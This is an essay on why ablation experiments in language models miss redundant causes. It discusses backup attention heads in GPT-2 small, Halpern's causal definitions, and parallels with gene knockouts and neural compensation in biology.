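*ProxySPEX* (2025) applies this approach to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model in practical use. The experiment took 96 attention heads at a time and measured the model's accuracy with 5,000 random subsets of them. At 1.7 seconds per subset, this takes a little over two hours, whereas testing every subset would take about 8 × 10²⁸ runs.

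Another option is to search for the worst case. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into parts and requires that removing any combination of the parts judged unimportant for an input should leave the output unchanged. This is stricter than only removing them all at once, because two parts whose effects cancel could be removed together without changing the output, while removing just one would change it. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the method tests random ones and others that an optimiser has chosen to change the output as much as possible. Passing is evidence that the parts are unimportant for that input, but not proof, because the optimiser may miss the worst case.

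### Finding backups by ablating twice

Gong and colleagues avoid most of the computation by narrowing the search. In their method, conditional co-ablation, they start from a set of heads already known to matter and look for the components that become important once those heads are ablated.

Their proof that a dormant backup can look like an irrelevant component in the intact model uses a very small system. Let q be 1 while the main heads work and 0 after their ablation, and let b be the output of a backup head, normally 1. The answer's score is

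q + (1 − q) × b.

A second head, n, also outputs 1 but has no influence on the score.

| | Score | Score without b | Score without n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main heads intact (q = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Main heads ablated (q = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the intact model, b and n have the same output, and ablating either changes nothing. Gradients don't distinguish them either, because the score's sensitivity to b is 1 − q, which is zero. Ablating the main heads makes the difference between b and n obvious.

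The conditional score follows directly from this. For each candidate head, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of ablating it in the intact model, then measure it again with the main heads missing, and take the growth between the two. They measure the size of an effect over the whole vocabulary, as the variance of the changes in the logits, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. If v(i) is the change in the logit of token i, p(i) its original probability and v̄ the weighted average change, then

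size = Σ p(i) × (v(i) − v̄)².

A change that shifts every logit equally has size zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities alone.

With three name movers ablated, a candidate head could take part in three pair interactions, three three-way interactions and one four-way interaction. The change in the candidate's effect on the logits is exactly the sum of these seven, so there is no need to measure them separately. Scoring the 141 other heads in GPT-2 small this way takes 283 runs. Measuring only the pair interactions takes 567 runs and misses the three-way and four-way interactions.

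As reported earlier, this score ranks a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time. That figure falls to 75.8 percent when the score uses only the effects measured after the name movers were removed, instead of comparing the two states. However, only four of the top eight heads were known backups, so the top of the list is more mixed than 94 percent suggests.

The ranking also depended on which heads were removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in how much damage they did, how far they moved the output and how deep they were in the model. When the 16 best-matched sets were ablated instead of the name movers, the ranking scored about 40 percent on average, worse than guessing. The known backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage in general.

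The proof covers only scores that treat each head in isolation. The blind spot it describes is narrower in practice, because real backups usually produce some output even when nothing is ablated, and researchers can use other information. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output followed that of the name movers reached 93 percent without any ablation. Ranking them by attention to the correct name reached 96 percent, but this requires knowing what name movers do.

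Adding the eight highest-scoring heads to a circuit without backups made it respond to losing the name movers more like the full model does, and its incompleteness fell from 0.47 to 0.24. With eight random heads, incompleteness was 0.50. Lower incompleteness does not necessarily mean that a score is better at finding the backups. The score that used only the ablated model was much worse at finding them, yet the heads it selected reduced incompleteness further, to 0.18.

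Outside GPT-2, the evidence for the method is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested eight other models, including Gemma-2-2B, OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. In each, they ablated the four strongest induction heads together with ten heads chosen using their score. The damage was between 1.9 and 22 times that from ten random heads. But an ordinary gradient-based score did about as well on average, and choosing heads by ablating them one at a time in the intact model produced more damaging sets in three of the eight. Nobody has identified the true backups in these models, so greater damage doesn't show that the method found them.

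A more direct test compared the score with the repair each head contributed, measured by holding the head at its original output while the main heads were missing. The two agreed in direction in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Conditional co-ablation is useful for finding heads that may compensate, but not yet for predicting how much each one will.

### Why the figures differ between ablations

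The measured effect of ablating the same three name movers varies across experiments. Ablation lowered the logit difference by about 0.18 in Wang and colleagues' experiment and by 0.28 in Gong and colleagues'. Using mean ablation, Erramilli found a fall of 0.46 on one template and an average fall of 0.30 across eight versions. His zero-ablation figures imply that removing the name movers raised the logit difference by about 0.12.

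Part of the spread comes from the choice of sentences, but Erramilli's last two figures use the same sentences and differ only in the replacement. Zero ablation also removes what those sentences have in common, which later components may rely on. Ahmad and colleagues add that the amount of signal removed varies from prompt to prompt.

The choice of replacement can even make a component disappear from the results. Induction head 5.5 helps detect that a name has occurred twice. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* ranks it second among all 144 heads when the replacement comes from a sentence with three unrelated names, but the head falls out of the top 26 when the replacement comes from the original sentence with its two names exchanged. The exchanged sentence still repeats a name, so patching hardly changes the head's output.

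Interactions have the same problem, since they depend on how far each component moves. Erramilli's three-way remainder almost doubled when he switched from mean to zero ablation. The order of his three pair interactions was more stable and stayed the same in all eight versions of the task under both kinds of ablation. Gong and colleagues' ranking of backup heads was also stable, scoring between 94 and 97 percent with four kinds of replacement. Such rankings are enough for choosing which heads to examine together. Predicting whether the model will still favor Bob over Alice also requires the sizes of the interactions, which apply only to the kind of ablation used to measure them.

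## Causes that make no difference when removed

In an ordinary run, the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small push the correct name ahead, yet ablating them barely reduces its lead. It would be strange to deny that they cause the lead, but also strange to call them the cause of something that would have happened anyway. Philosophers and lawyers have long dealt with this problem, and their distinctions also apply to ablation experiments.

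### Lewis's theory and its hard cases

An obvious test for a cause is whether the effect would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. In *Causation* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis uses it to define causal dependence. An event e depends on an event c when it is true that "if c had not been, e never had existed". To decide what would have happened, Lewis looks for the possible world without c that differs least from the actual one. Researchers who study a neural network can skip that step because they can rerun the prompt with one component's output replaced.

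Lewis distinguished causation from dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates the difference with two assassins who take aim at a dictator. The second holds fire only because the first shoots. The death doesn't depend on the first assassin's taking aim, since the second would otherwise have fired. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and another would have produced it had the first been absent. For Lewis, c causes e if a chain of dependences leads from c to e. Here, the bullet in flight depends on the first assassin's aim, and the death depends on the bullet in flight, because by then the second assassin has already given up.

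In a case discussed in Lewis's *Causation as Influence* (2000), Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle stood. Suzy's throw clearly broke the bottle. But Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown, or even if her rock had vanished in mid-air, so no chain of dependences connects her throw to the shattering.

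If both rocks had hit at the same moment, and either alone would have been enough, this would be a case of overdetermination. Neither child would have a better claim to be the cause. Lewis set such symmetrical cases aside because he had no firm opinion about them.

In his later theory, Lewis also considers when and how an effect happens. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have shattered slightly later and in a slightly different way. This approach seems to suit neural networks, because their scores can shift by small amounts. However, nearly everything makes some small difference. Lewis notes that even a distant planet's gravity slightly alters how the bottle breaks. He replies that we can neglect such differences as long as Suzy's throw makes a bigger difference than Billy's. Self-repair can undermine this reply by making the main cause's difference smaller than the backup's.

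### What single ablations miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers take the counterfactual theory for granted and overlook its hard cases. If they ablate components one at a time and keep only those whose ablation changes the output, they will systematically miss redundant causes. Mueller imagines two neurons that both activate a third. Either one alone brings it close to its maximum, so ablating one has little effect. The two neurons could be nearly interchangeable on questions about countries even if one responds to geographical terms and the other to political terms.

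Mueller classes backup heads as a case of preemption and expects single ablations to find the main component but miss the backup. When compensation is complete, however, they would miss the main component too. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) points out that changing any one candidate leaves the outcome the same in both preemption and overdetermination. In the smaller Pythia models, ablating the leading heads on the name task even improved the result slightly.

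Mueller argues against accepting a few missed causes to keep the search manageable. Models may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, he says, so the gaps would distort the overall picture. That is plausible, but he does not measure the distortion. He also concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push in the same direction, their effects usually add up, which makes each one detectable. The closest evidence since then is probably Edin and colleagues' finding of redundant scores inside attention heads, although they did not measure the effect on the model's output.

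Mueller recommends also testing the effect of activating an inactive component, as denoising does. But *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* shows that this test can miss causes too. In GPT-2 small, restoring a duplicate token head to its normal output has almost no effect when the rest of the model is running on an altered prompt, because the head matters only when other heads are also active.

### Dependence along a chain

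Mueller's other argument concerns chains of causes, and he illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls down a mountain towards a hiker, who notices it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking. But the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved, so survival doesn't depend on the boulder. Dependence is not transitive, meaning that the last event in a chain doesn't always depend on the first, even when each event depends on the one before it.

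Lewis's definition implies that the boulder caused the hiker to survive, and he accepted this. He argued that this sounds wrong only because boulders usually kill people, whereas this one prompted the movement that saved the hiker. Philosophers still disagree about that, but they agree that the hiker survives with or without the boulder.

McGrath and colleagues' erasure circuit has the same structure, because f always cancels the value u that x writes. The output depends on f, and f depends on x, but changing x leaves the output at 0. Someone who followed the arrows from x to f to the output could wrongly conclude that ablating x would change the output.

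Mueller expects this to be common in neural networks. In a chain of three components where each depends on the one before, the last is sure to depend on the first if every path between them passes through the middle one, and if the first can set the middle one to any of its possible values. Individual heads and neurons rarely meet these conditions, since information can usually take another route. Every path passes through the whole residual stream at a given layer, but that is too large to interpret easily. Mueller therefore advises researchers to read each arrow in a circuit diagram as a claim only about the two components it connects.

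Keeping only the components that affect the output creates the opposite problem, because it can leave out how the model builds an intermediate result. A previous circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M included a feature that promotes the next number but nothing that fed into it. A feature here is a pattern of activity that a separate program has learned to pick out. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the final output and found earlier features that respond to particular numbers, then to sequences of numbers, and then to increasing sequences.

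### Holding other facts fixed

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposes a repair for the but-for test in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). He describes the rock-throwing case with variables that are 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

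If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have hit the bottle and shattered it anyway. Halpern's test therefore holds some of the other facts as they actually were. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause by this test, because the bottle shatters without it whichever other facts we hold at their actual values.

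Halpern's full definition has three conditions. First, the cause and the effect must both have happened. Second, changing the cause must remove the effect while some set of other variables, possibly none, stays at its actual values. Third, no smaller part of the cause may meet the first two conditions. Halpern uses "witness" for the variables held fixed, their values, and the changed value of the cause. In work on language models, a witness is a component held at its original value.

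Earlier versions of the definition, which Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, also allowed variables to take values they never actually had. For example, one could suppose that Billy hadn't thrown. These versions therefore needed an extra condition to stop the same reasoning from making Billy's throw a cause.

The result is different for overdetermination. Suppose lightning and an arsonist's match both start a forest fire, and either would have been enough. If we hold the match fixed and remove the lightning, the forest still burns. We have to remove both to prevent the fire, so the two together are the cause, and each is part of that cause.

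Halpern's test can distinguish the two hypothetical networks described earlier, which give the same scores under every ordinary ablation. In both networks, either head A or head B alone is enough for the full score of 2. Both heads are always active in one network, while B is only a backup in the other.

| Network | Score without A, B free to respond | Score without A, B held at its original output | Role of A | Role of B |
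|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads active | 2 | 2 | Part of the cause | Part of the cause |
| B as backup | 2 | 0 | Cause | Not a cause |

GPT-2 small falls between these two cases. By Gong and colleagues' measure, the backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact run, so they were also contributing causes. Only the increase of 1.11 after the name movers were removed resembles Billy's rock.

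### Witnesses in language models

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, turn Halpern's idea into a score for groups of components. They patch in the group's outputs from an altered prompt and measure how far the logit difference falls. Meanwhile, they hold some later components at their original outputs so that those components can't compensate. On the name task, this reverses the ranking of the two groups:

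| Group | Effect with later heads free to respond | Effect with witnesses, averaged over different choices |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup heads | 0.74 | 0.60 |

When the later heads are free to respond, the backups appear about five times as important as the name movers. With witnesses, the name movers have almost twice the effect of the backups. But the first ranking depends on the experiment. In Erramilli's test with mean ablation, the name movers had the larger effect even without witnesses.

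Even the higher score doesn't show that the name movers determine which name the model ranks first. A loss of 1.16 from Wang and colleagues' average lead of 3.56 would still leave the right name ahead by 2.40. The score is better evidence that the name movers affect the size of the lead.

Witnesses can also credit a component with an effect that the network normally cancels. In the erasure circuit, holding f at −u and setting x to 0 changes the output from 0 to −u. By Halpern's test, x is therefore a cause of the zero output, although the output would normally be zero for any value of x. Halpern discusses a similar case in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poison fixed, the antidote counts as a cause of the victim's survival, which seems wrong. Halpern avoids this verdict only by adding judgements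 about which situations are normal. In GPT-2 small, holding negative head 10.7 fixed keeps it suppressing the name as strongly as before, even after the name movers' signal has gone. Some of the name movers' higher score may therefore reflect output that head 10.7 would ordinarily have cancelled.

Researchers rarely know in advance which components to hold fixed, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many choices. Each random draw divides the components into a group to replace, a set of later components to hold fixed, and the rest, which can respond as usual. Testing every division is impossible in a large model. They therefore train a program called JuntaLearner to find the groups with the largest effects:

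1. It gives each attention head an adjustable number that controls how likely the head is to be in the group.
2. It draws several groups, along with witnesses if the settings call for them, and measures each group's effect on pairs of prompts.
3. It adjusts the numbers to favour heads from groups with larger effects.
4. It repeats this with smaller and smaller groups. For Llama-3.1-8B, the sizes are 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7.

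Ablating a large group of heads can remove a main head and its backup together, which reveals effects that don't appear when heads are ablated one at a time. Ablating smaller groups then helps separate the heads that matter from those that happened to be sampled with them.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the rankings on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how much performance a circuit retained by itself and how much the model lost when they disabled the circuit. They also subtracted the average damage to other tasks from that loss. The scores below give more weight to small circuits and have a maximum of 1.

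| Method | Loss when disabled | Performance retained | Loss minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching heads one at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner was hardly better than patching single heads. The first row looks stronger, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose its settings using the same scores they report. The gains were clearer on Llama-3.1-8B, where the single setting beat all rival methods on all three measures when averaged over the tasks. JuntaLearner was also faster, taking 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching each head separately.

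Witnesses contributed little to these results. The single setting for each model used none, and the improvement in all three models came from training on large groups first. Holding all the eligible later heads fixed lowered every score on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3, it made circuits more specific to their task but worse on the other two measures.

This is less surprising because the final tests let every component outside the disabled group respond, so they measure what the model does without a circuit. Witnesses block some of that response to show what the circuit contributed in the original run. A method can be good at finding that contribution without being good at predicting the effects of disabling the circuit.

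### What caused an output and what would happen without the cause

Saying that a component caused an output is different from saying what the output would be without that component. The bottle example shows how a model can get either claim right and the other wrong. The table compares Halpern's equations with two simpler models.

| Situation | Model 1: shatters if Suzy throws | Model 2: shatters if either child throws | Halpern's equations |
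|---|---|---|---|
| Both throw | Shatters | Shatters | Shatters |
| Only Billy throws | Stays whole | Shatters | Shatters |
| Only Suzy throws | Shatters | Shatters | Shatters |
| Neither throws | Stays whole | Stays whole | Stays whole |
| Only Billy throws, and someone catches his rock | Stays whole | No answer | Stays whole |

Model 1 identifies the right cause but wrongly predicts that the bottle survives if only Billy throws. Model 2 correctly predicts the result of every combination of throws but doesn't identify whose rock broke the bottle, because it treats the children alike. Halpern's equations identify the right cause and also predict every result correctly. The equation that makes Billy's throw a backup also lets us predict that the bottle will shatter without Suzy's.

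Because of redundancy, the name mover heads can produce most of the correct name's lead, and the lead can still survive their ablation. So we can't infer from their contribution that the lead would disappear without them, or from the lead's survival that they did nothing. A complete causal model can still predict the effect of the ablation correctly, because it includes the backup heads.

Knowing more about a system may make it possible to predict an outcome without making it possible to determine what caused it. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, describes a man, Bob, who dies after Jane gives him half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. Under Halpern's definition, if Julie could have given him nothing, she is the cause and Jane is no part of it. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane is part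 of the cause, even though both women acted exactly as before. Dyrkolbotn sees no good reason why Jane's role should depend on options that Julie did not take.

Ablation raises the same difficulty, because the researcher chooses the replacement value. Suppose one head writes 0.5, another writes 1, and the model gives the right answer if the total is at least 1. Replacing the second head's output with 0 is enough to change the answer, so the first head is not part of the cause. If the replacement is an average value of 0.5, the answer changes only when the first head is ablated too, so the first head becomes part of the cause. Both results follow from the same rule, which is enough to predict the answer in every case.

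### When nobody has a complete model that people can read

A critic could accept this distinction and still object that nobody has the equivalent of Halpern's equations for a language model. The network itself is in one sense a complete model, since we can run it without a component and see what happens. But each such run is an experiment, and we can't use its result to predict the next one.

Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about a model that complies with a harmful request. If changing its internal state on the same prompt makes it refuse, this shows that the change would have caused a refusal in that run. Showing that the change would also work on other prompts would require a structural model.

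The critic is therefore right about an account limited to the claim that the name movers copy the right name. Like Model 1, that account identifies a real cause but leaves out what happens when the cause is missing. But an account can make predictions without being complete. Model 2 leaves out the rocks' flight and still predicts the result of every combination of throws. An account has to include the routes that matter for the intervention in question, but it can leave out much else. Erramilli's rule for GPT-2 small, for example, predicted untested combinations well from the number of heads missing from each group and a few interactions.

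Erramilli could write such a rule because earlier researchers had already found the backup heads. In a less familiar model, researchers may not know that their account is missing a route. Ablating the main component can reveal a dormant backup, but not a third component that activates only when both are missing.

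## Modularity, gene knockouts and brain lesions

To predict what a system will do without one of its parts, we have to assume that the other parts keep following the same rules, a condition philosophers of science call modularity. Many biological systems seem to violate it, because animals often develop normally after losing a gene that looked important. Some philosophers conclude that changing one part at a time is a poor way to learn how such systems work. Self-repair raises the same worry about ablation.

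### Changing one rule and keeping the others

Boone's *Robustness and Modularity* uses the philosopher James Woodward's 2008 definition of modularity. A set of equations is modular if each equation keeps holding under some range of changes to the variables on its right-hand side, and if the variable on its left-hand side can be set from outside in a way that disrupts only that equation.

Boone's example is a mousetrap. With invented numbers, its equations might be

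hammer position = catch position + bar position

force = 2 × hammer position + spring strength.

If the catch is at 1, the bar at 2 and the spring has strength 4, the hammer is at 3 and the force is 10. If someone holds the hammer at 1, the first equation no longer applies, but the second gives a force of 6. This counterfactual claim depends on modularity, because if holding the hammer also turned the 2 into a 4, the force would be 8.

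Substituting the first equation into the second gives

force = 2 × catch position + 2 × bar position + spring strength.

This equation is right whenever the trap works normally. But it doesn't include the hammer, so it can't predict what happens when someone holds the hammer.

In *Mechanistic Explanation*, Woodward (2013) cautions that modularity requires only that when an early part fails, later parts respond to any given input as before. Their outputs may still be very different, because their inputs have changed. Modularity also doesn't require effects to be additive. Striking a match lights it only if there is oxygen, so the two causes interact, but a lit match starts a fire in the same way however it was lit. The interactions between heads in GPT-2 small are therefore compatible with modularity.

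Woodward also treats modularity as a feature of descriptions and a matter of degree. A description of the brain in terms of "emotion" and "judgement" might fail the test badly, while a description of the same brain in terms of neurons does much better.

### Cartwright's toaster

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright denies that causes have to be modular. In *Modularity* (2001), she discusses a strong version of the condition, which requires every effect in a system to have its own cause that can change it without directly changing anything else. Her counterexample is a toaster in which a lever moves the rack and also breaks the electrical circuit. A bolt joins the rack to the lever, so nothing in the working toaster can move the rack alone, but the lever still causes the rack to move.

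She also imagines a device that works only in a vacuum and is sealed so that nobody can reach one step without disturbing all of them. Anyone who thinks causation requires modularity must say either that such a device is impossible or that its steps don't cause one another, and neither claim seems plausible.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replies that two effects rarely share every factor they depend on. The bolt, for example, matters to the rack but not to the circuit. Cartwright answers that the bolt is part of what makes this a working toaster rather than one of the causes operating inside it. She thinks people value modularity because it makes experiments easy and then mistake that convenience for part of what causation is.

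The dispute continued over the causal Markov condition, which is roughly the condition that, given its direct causes, a variable is statistically independent of everything except its own effects. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, argued that this condition is implicit in the idea that we can use causes to manipulate their effects. After Cartwright criticised the argument, Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, acknowledged gaps and restated it. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, replied that the proof was still invalid.

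Cartwright is persuasive about causation in general, but her objection barely weakens claims about neural networks, because a program can overwrite one attention head's output without directly changing another's. The objection could apply if the variables were concepts that a researcher reads from overlapping sets of neurons, since changing one concept might then unavoidably change another.

### Mitchell's argument from knockouts

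Sandra Mitchell, a philosopher of biology, bases her objection on gene knockouts, in which researchers disable a gene before an animal develops. Boone reports Mitchell's estimate that up to 30 percent of these experiments have little or no visible effect, though others put the share at 10 to 15 percent. Sometimes a second copy of the gene takes over, which Mitchell does not regard as a serious problem. She is concerned about cases where the network of genes seems to reorganise, so that genes the researchers did not alter begin to interact differently. The rules that described how those genes interacted before the knockout would then be useless for predicting the result, and modularity would fail.

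However, a missing effect is weak evidence of reorganisation, because researchers may not have tested for the effect that a knockout does have. Boone describes mice that lacked a certain hormone receptor but seemed normal on a long list of tests. During an unrelated stress test that involved swimming, researchers noticed that these mice stayed wet for longer. A gland defect made their coats hold nearly twice the usual amount of water. The German Mouse Clinic ran standardised tests on more than 80 knockout lines and found previously unknown effects in 95 percent of them.

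Even a real backup can fit a modular description, as the review of Mitchell's *Unsimple Truths* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews shows with a small model. Let X be 1 when a gene is present and 0 when it is missing. Then

Y = 1 − X

W = 1 − X

Z = 1 if X is 1, or if Y and W are both 1.

Gene X produces trait Z and suppresses Y and W, which together could also produce Z. Knocking out the gene sets X to 0, so Y and W become 1 and Z stays at 1. All three equations hold before and after the knockout. Mitchell objects that such a model would have to list every physically possible way of producing the trait. But according to the review, the model needs to list only the ways available to the organism.

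That answer is right in principle but hard to apply, because biologists still have to find the backups. The same difficulty arises in language models, where the weights determine which compensating routes exist but nobody can list those routes by reading the weights.

### Fish that compensate for a missing gene

Zebrafish provide the clearest evidence that compensation can depend on how researchers disable a gene. Researchers can mutate the gene permanently or suppress it temporarily, which is called a knockdown. They can knock down a gene by injecting an embryo with a morpholino, a synthetic strand that binds to the gene's messenger RNA (mRNA).

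*Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2015) compared mutation and knockdown of *egfl7*, a gene active in blood vessels. The knockdown caused severe vessel defects, but most mutants had no obvious defects (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017, *Genetic compensation*). To check whether the morpholino used for the knockdown was toxic, Rossi and colleagues injected it into the mutants, which already lacked the working gene. They saw little or no damage, so toxicity couldn't explain the difference. Related proteins called Emilins had increased in the mutants but not in the knockdown embryos.

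This shows that other genes responded to the mutation, but it doesn't prove that their response protected the fish. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* reports a more direct test on another gene, *bag3*. Mutants without it stayed healthy and produced more of a similar protein, Bag2. The researchers then suppressed *bag2* with a morpholino:

| Fish | *bag2* active | *bag2* suppressed |
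|---|---|---|
| Normal | Healthy | Healthy |
| *bag3* mutant | Healthy | Severe heart and muscle defects |

Suppressing *bag2* reveals its importance only when *bag3* is also missing. Ablating attention heads twice to find backups follows the same logic.

Rossi and colleagues found that a mutation in a different gene, *vegfaa*, increased the activity of its relative *vegfab*. Blocking the function of the *vegfaa* protein did not increase *vegfab* activity, although it harmed the fish in much the same way as the mutation. The lost function therefore did not trigger the response.

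Later work suggested that compensation is triggered when cells break down the faulty mRNA that many mutations produce. In *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* (2019), El-Brolosy and colleagues found that mutants that made no mRNA from the damaged gene did not increase the activity of related genes, and had worse defects than mutants that made faulty mRNA and broke it down. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* describes a similar response in another gene family. In human cells, this response appeared only early in their development into neurons.

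*Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* notes that many mismatches between mutants and knockdowns come from toxic or unintended effects of the morpholinos rather than from compensation. *klf2a sh317 Mutant Zebrafish Do Not Recapitulate Morpholino-Induced Vascular and Haematopoietic Phenotypes* considers that explanation for its mutants, which were healthy despite earlier reports of heart and vessel defects after knockdown. Whether a mutant seems healthy also depends on what researchers examine. In *Epidermal growth factor-like domain 7 drives brain lymphatic endothelial cell development*, *egfl7* mutants again had normal blood vessels, but certain lymphatic cells in their brains failed to form their usual loops.

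### Silencing a brain area or removing it

Neuroscientists face a similar choice, since they can silence a brain area briefly or destroy it. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy and colleagues did both. Briefly silencing the motor cortex of rats severely disrupted learned movements, and briefly silencing an area called Nif in songbirds severely disrupted their song. Both skills recovered without retraining after permanent lesions to the same areas.

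Otchy and colleagues concluded that temporary silencing was the more misleading method here, even though a lesion gives the brain time to compensate. Silencing Nif also disturbed HVC, a later area that controls song. After a lesion, this disturbance faded within days, as the song recovered. The silenced birds sang badly because HVC had suddenly lost its usual input, not because Nif held the instructions for the song.

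Ablating a head is more like silencing neurons than like a brain lesion, because it is instant and reversible and leaves no time to adapt. Like silencing, it can disturb later components that could have worked without the head. Ablation can therefore exaggerate a head's importance, although compensation within the run can also hide it.

### One neuron, two ways to compensate

The closest biological parallel to self-repair comes from single neurons. Boone describes experiments by Swensen and Bean (2005) on Purkinje cells, neurons in the cerebellum that fire in bursts. A burst depends on slightly more current flowing into the cell than out. Sodium carries much of the inward current, and potassium carries current out.

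Swensen and Bean first blocked sodium channels with a fast-acting drug. This made the cell's electrical spikes smaller, which roughly halved the potassium currents. In an invented example, 10 units flow in and 9 flow out, leaving a surplus of 1. If the drug reduces the inflow to 6 and the outflow drops to 5, the surplus is still 1 and the cell keeps firing in bursts.

They then studied mice born without one type of sodium channel. These mice's Purkinje cells also fired in bursts, but for a different reason. More calcium flowed into the cells, and the potassium current that normally responds to calcium responded less strongly.

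The drug experiment closely resembles what happens in a language model when an opposing component has less to oppose. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small suppresses a name less when the name movers predict it less strongly, and the potassium current opposes the sodium current less when the spike is smaller. In both cases the opposing part follows the same rule as before, but its input has changed.

Boone argues that both experiments respect modularity, because the knockout itself caused the later changes in the cell. He makes a similar point about spiders, which walk badly just after losing a leg but recover as they adjust how they move their remaining legs. Modularity can hold over a short period even if the system later changes.

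His argument works better for the drug than for the knockout. In the knockout mice, the link between calcium and potassium changed, and Woodward's definition requires the other equations to stay the same. We can restore modularity by treating the strength of that link as a variable with its own rule, perhaps depending on how often the cell has fired. But then we need to know that rule, and Boone acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out the mechanism.

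### Frozen weights

A language model's weights do not change while it runs, so after an ablation every other component still applies the same function to its input from the residual stream, though that input may have changed. Modularity therefore holds at the level of the full computation, even when self-repair occurs.

Modularity fails for summaries that describe a component by its usual contribution. For example, "the backup heads add 0.57" uses a figure that Gong and colleagues measured in the intact model, so it would have to be revised after the ablation, as critics of modularity such as Mitchell would expect. That figure is an output, whereas the line that Ahmad and colleagues fitted to later components describes how they respond, so the line can stay the same while their contribution changes.

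Woodward's first condition requires only that an equation hold over some range of changes, and this line holds over a range that excludes many zero ablations. Similarly, Purkinje cells keep firing in bursts only until they lose about half of their sodium conductance.

We could also describe the model more coarsely. If we treat the name movers and backup heads as one group, ablating the group has a large effect, and we no longer have to account for one half compensating for the other. *Functional Stability and Systems Level Causation* (2022) makes a related argument about organisms, using their stability in knockout experiments to defend causes at a higher level than single genes. But a claim about the whole group doesn't predict what happens when only some of its heads fail.

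The modularity of the full computation is little help, because a complete simulation of a cell would be modular too, and people could not read it. There is also a lot of freedom in choosing a short description. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated searches of the same model returned different circuits that did the same computation, and compares this to biological degeneracy. Observing normal behaviour may not be enough to tell such circuits apart. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (Paclet and Duprat, 2026) cites two circuits in a crab's stomach that behave alike until one particular disturbance makes them diverge.

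Biologists have defined almost the same measure as researchers who study self-repair. A Santa Fe Institute (2008) presentation defines robustness to a knockout as what a component contributes minus how much the system changes without it. This similarity doesn't mean that biological systems and language models compensate in the same way, because the measure doesn't capture what changed or how long the change took.

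### Compensation over longer periods

How much of the biology applies to a language model depends on how long the model has to respond to the damage.

| Period | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Within one run | The outputs of later components | The weights and the text |
| While the model writes more text | Those outputs and the text the model reads | The weights |
| During retraining | The weights | Only what the researcher chooses to hold fixed |

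Within one run, information passes through the model's layers once, so no component can check the final output and correct it. The drug-treated neuron is a reasonable comparison, as are some cases of genetic compensation. El-Brolosy and Stainier describe mice that lack the protein RPL22 but still make proteins normally. RPL22 usually suppresses the gene for a closely related protein, so removing it makes that gene more active through regulation that already existed.

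Each token a model writes becomes part of its input, so an ablation can affect later tokens through the text it has already changed. Suppose an ablation makes a model write "John" where it would have written "Mary". With the same weights, the model might then add "or rather, Mary", which would look like repair, or write the rest of the story as if John were right, which would spread the damage. Most of the experiments described so far scored a single next token, so they provide little evidence about these later effects. Researchers can separate them from the ablation's direct effect on each prediction by giving the intact and ablated models the same text at every step and comparing their scores.

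Retraining can rebuild an ability in other parts of the model. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), Lo, Cohen and Barez removed neurons that represented a concept, then trained the models further, and the models quickly regained their performance. The concept reappeared partly in neurons that already represented similar concepts, and more advanced concepts moved to earlier layers.

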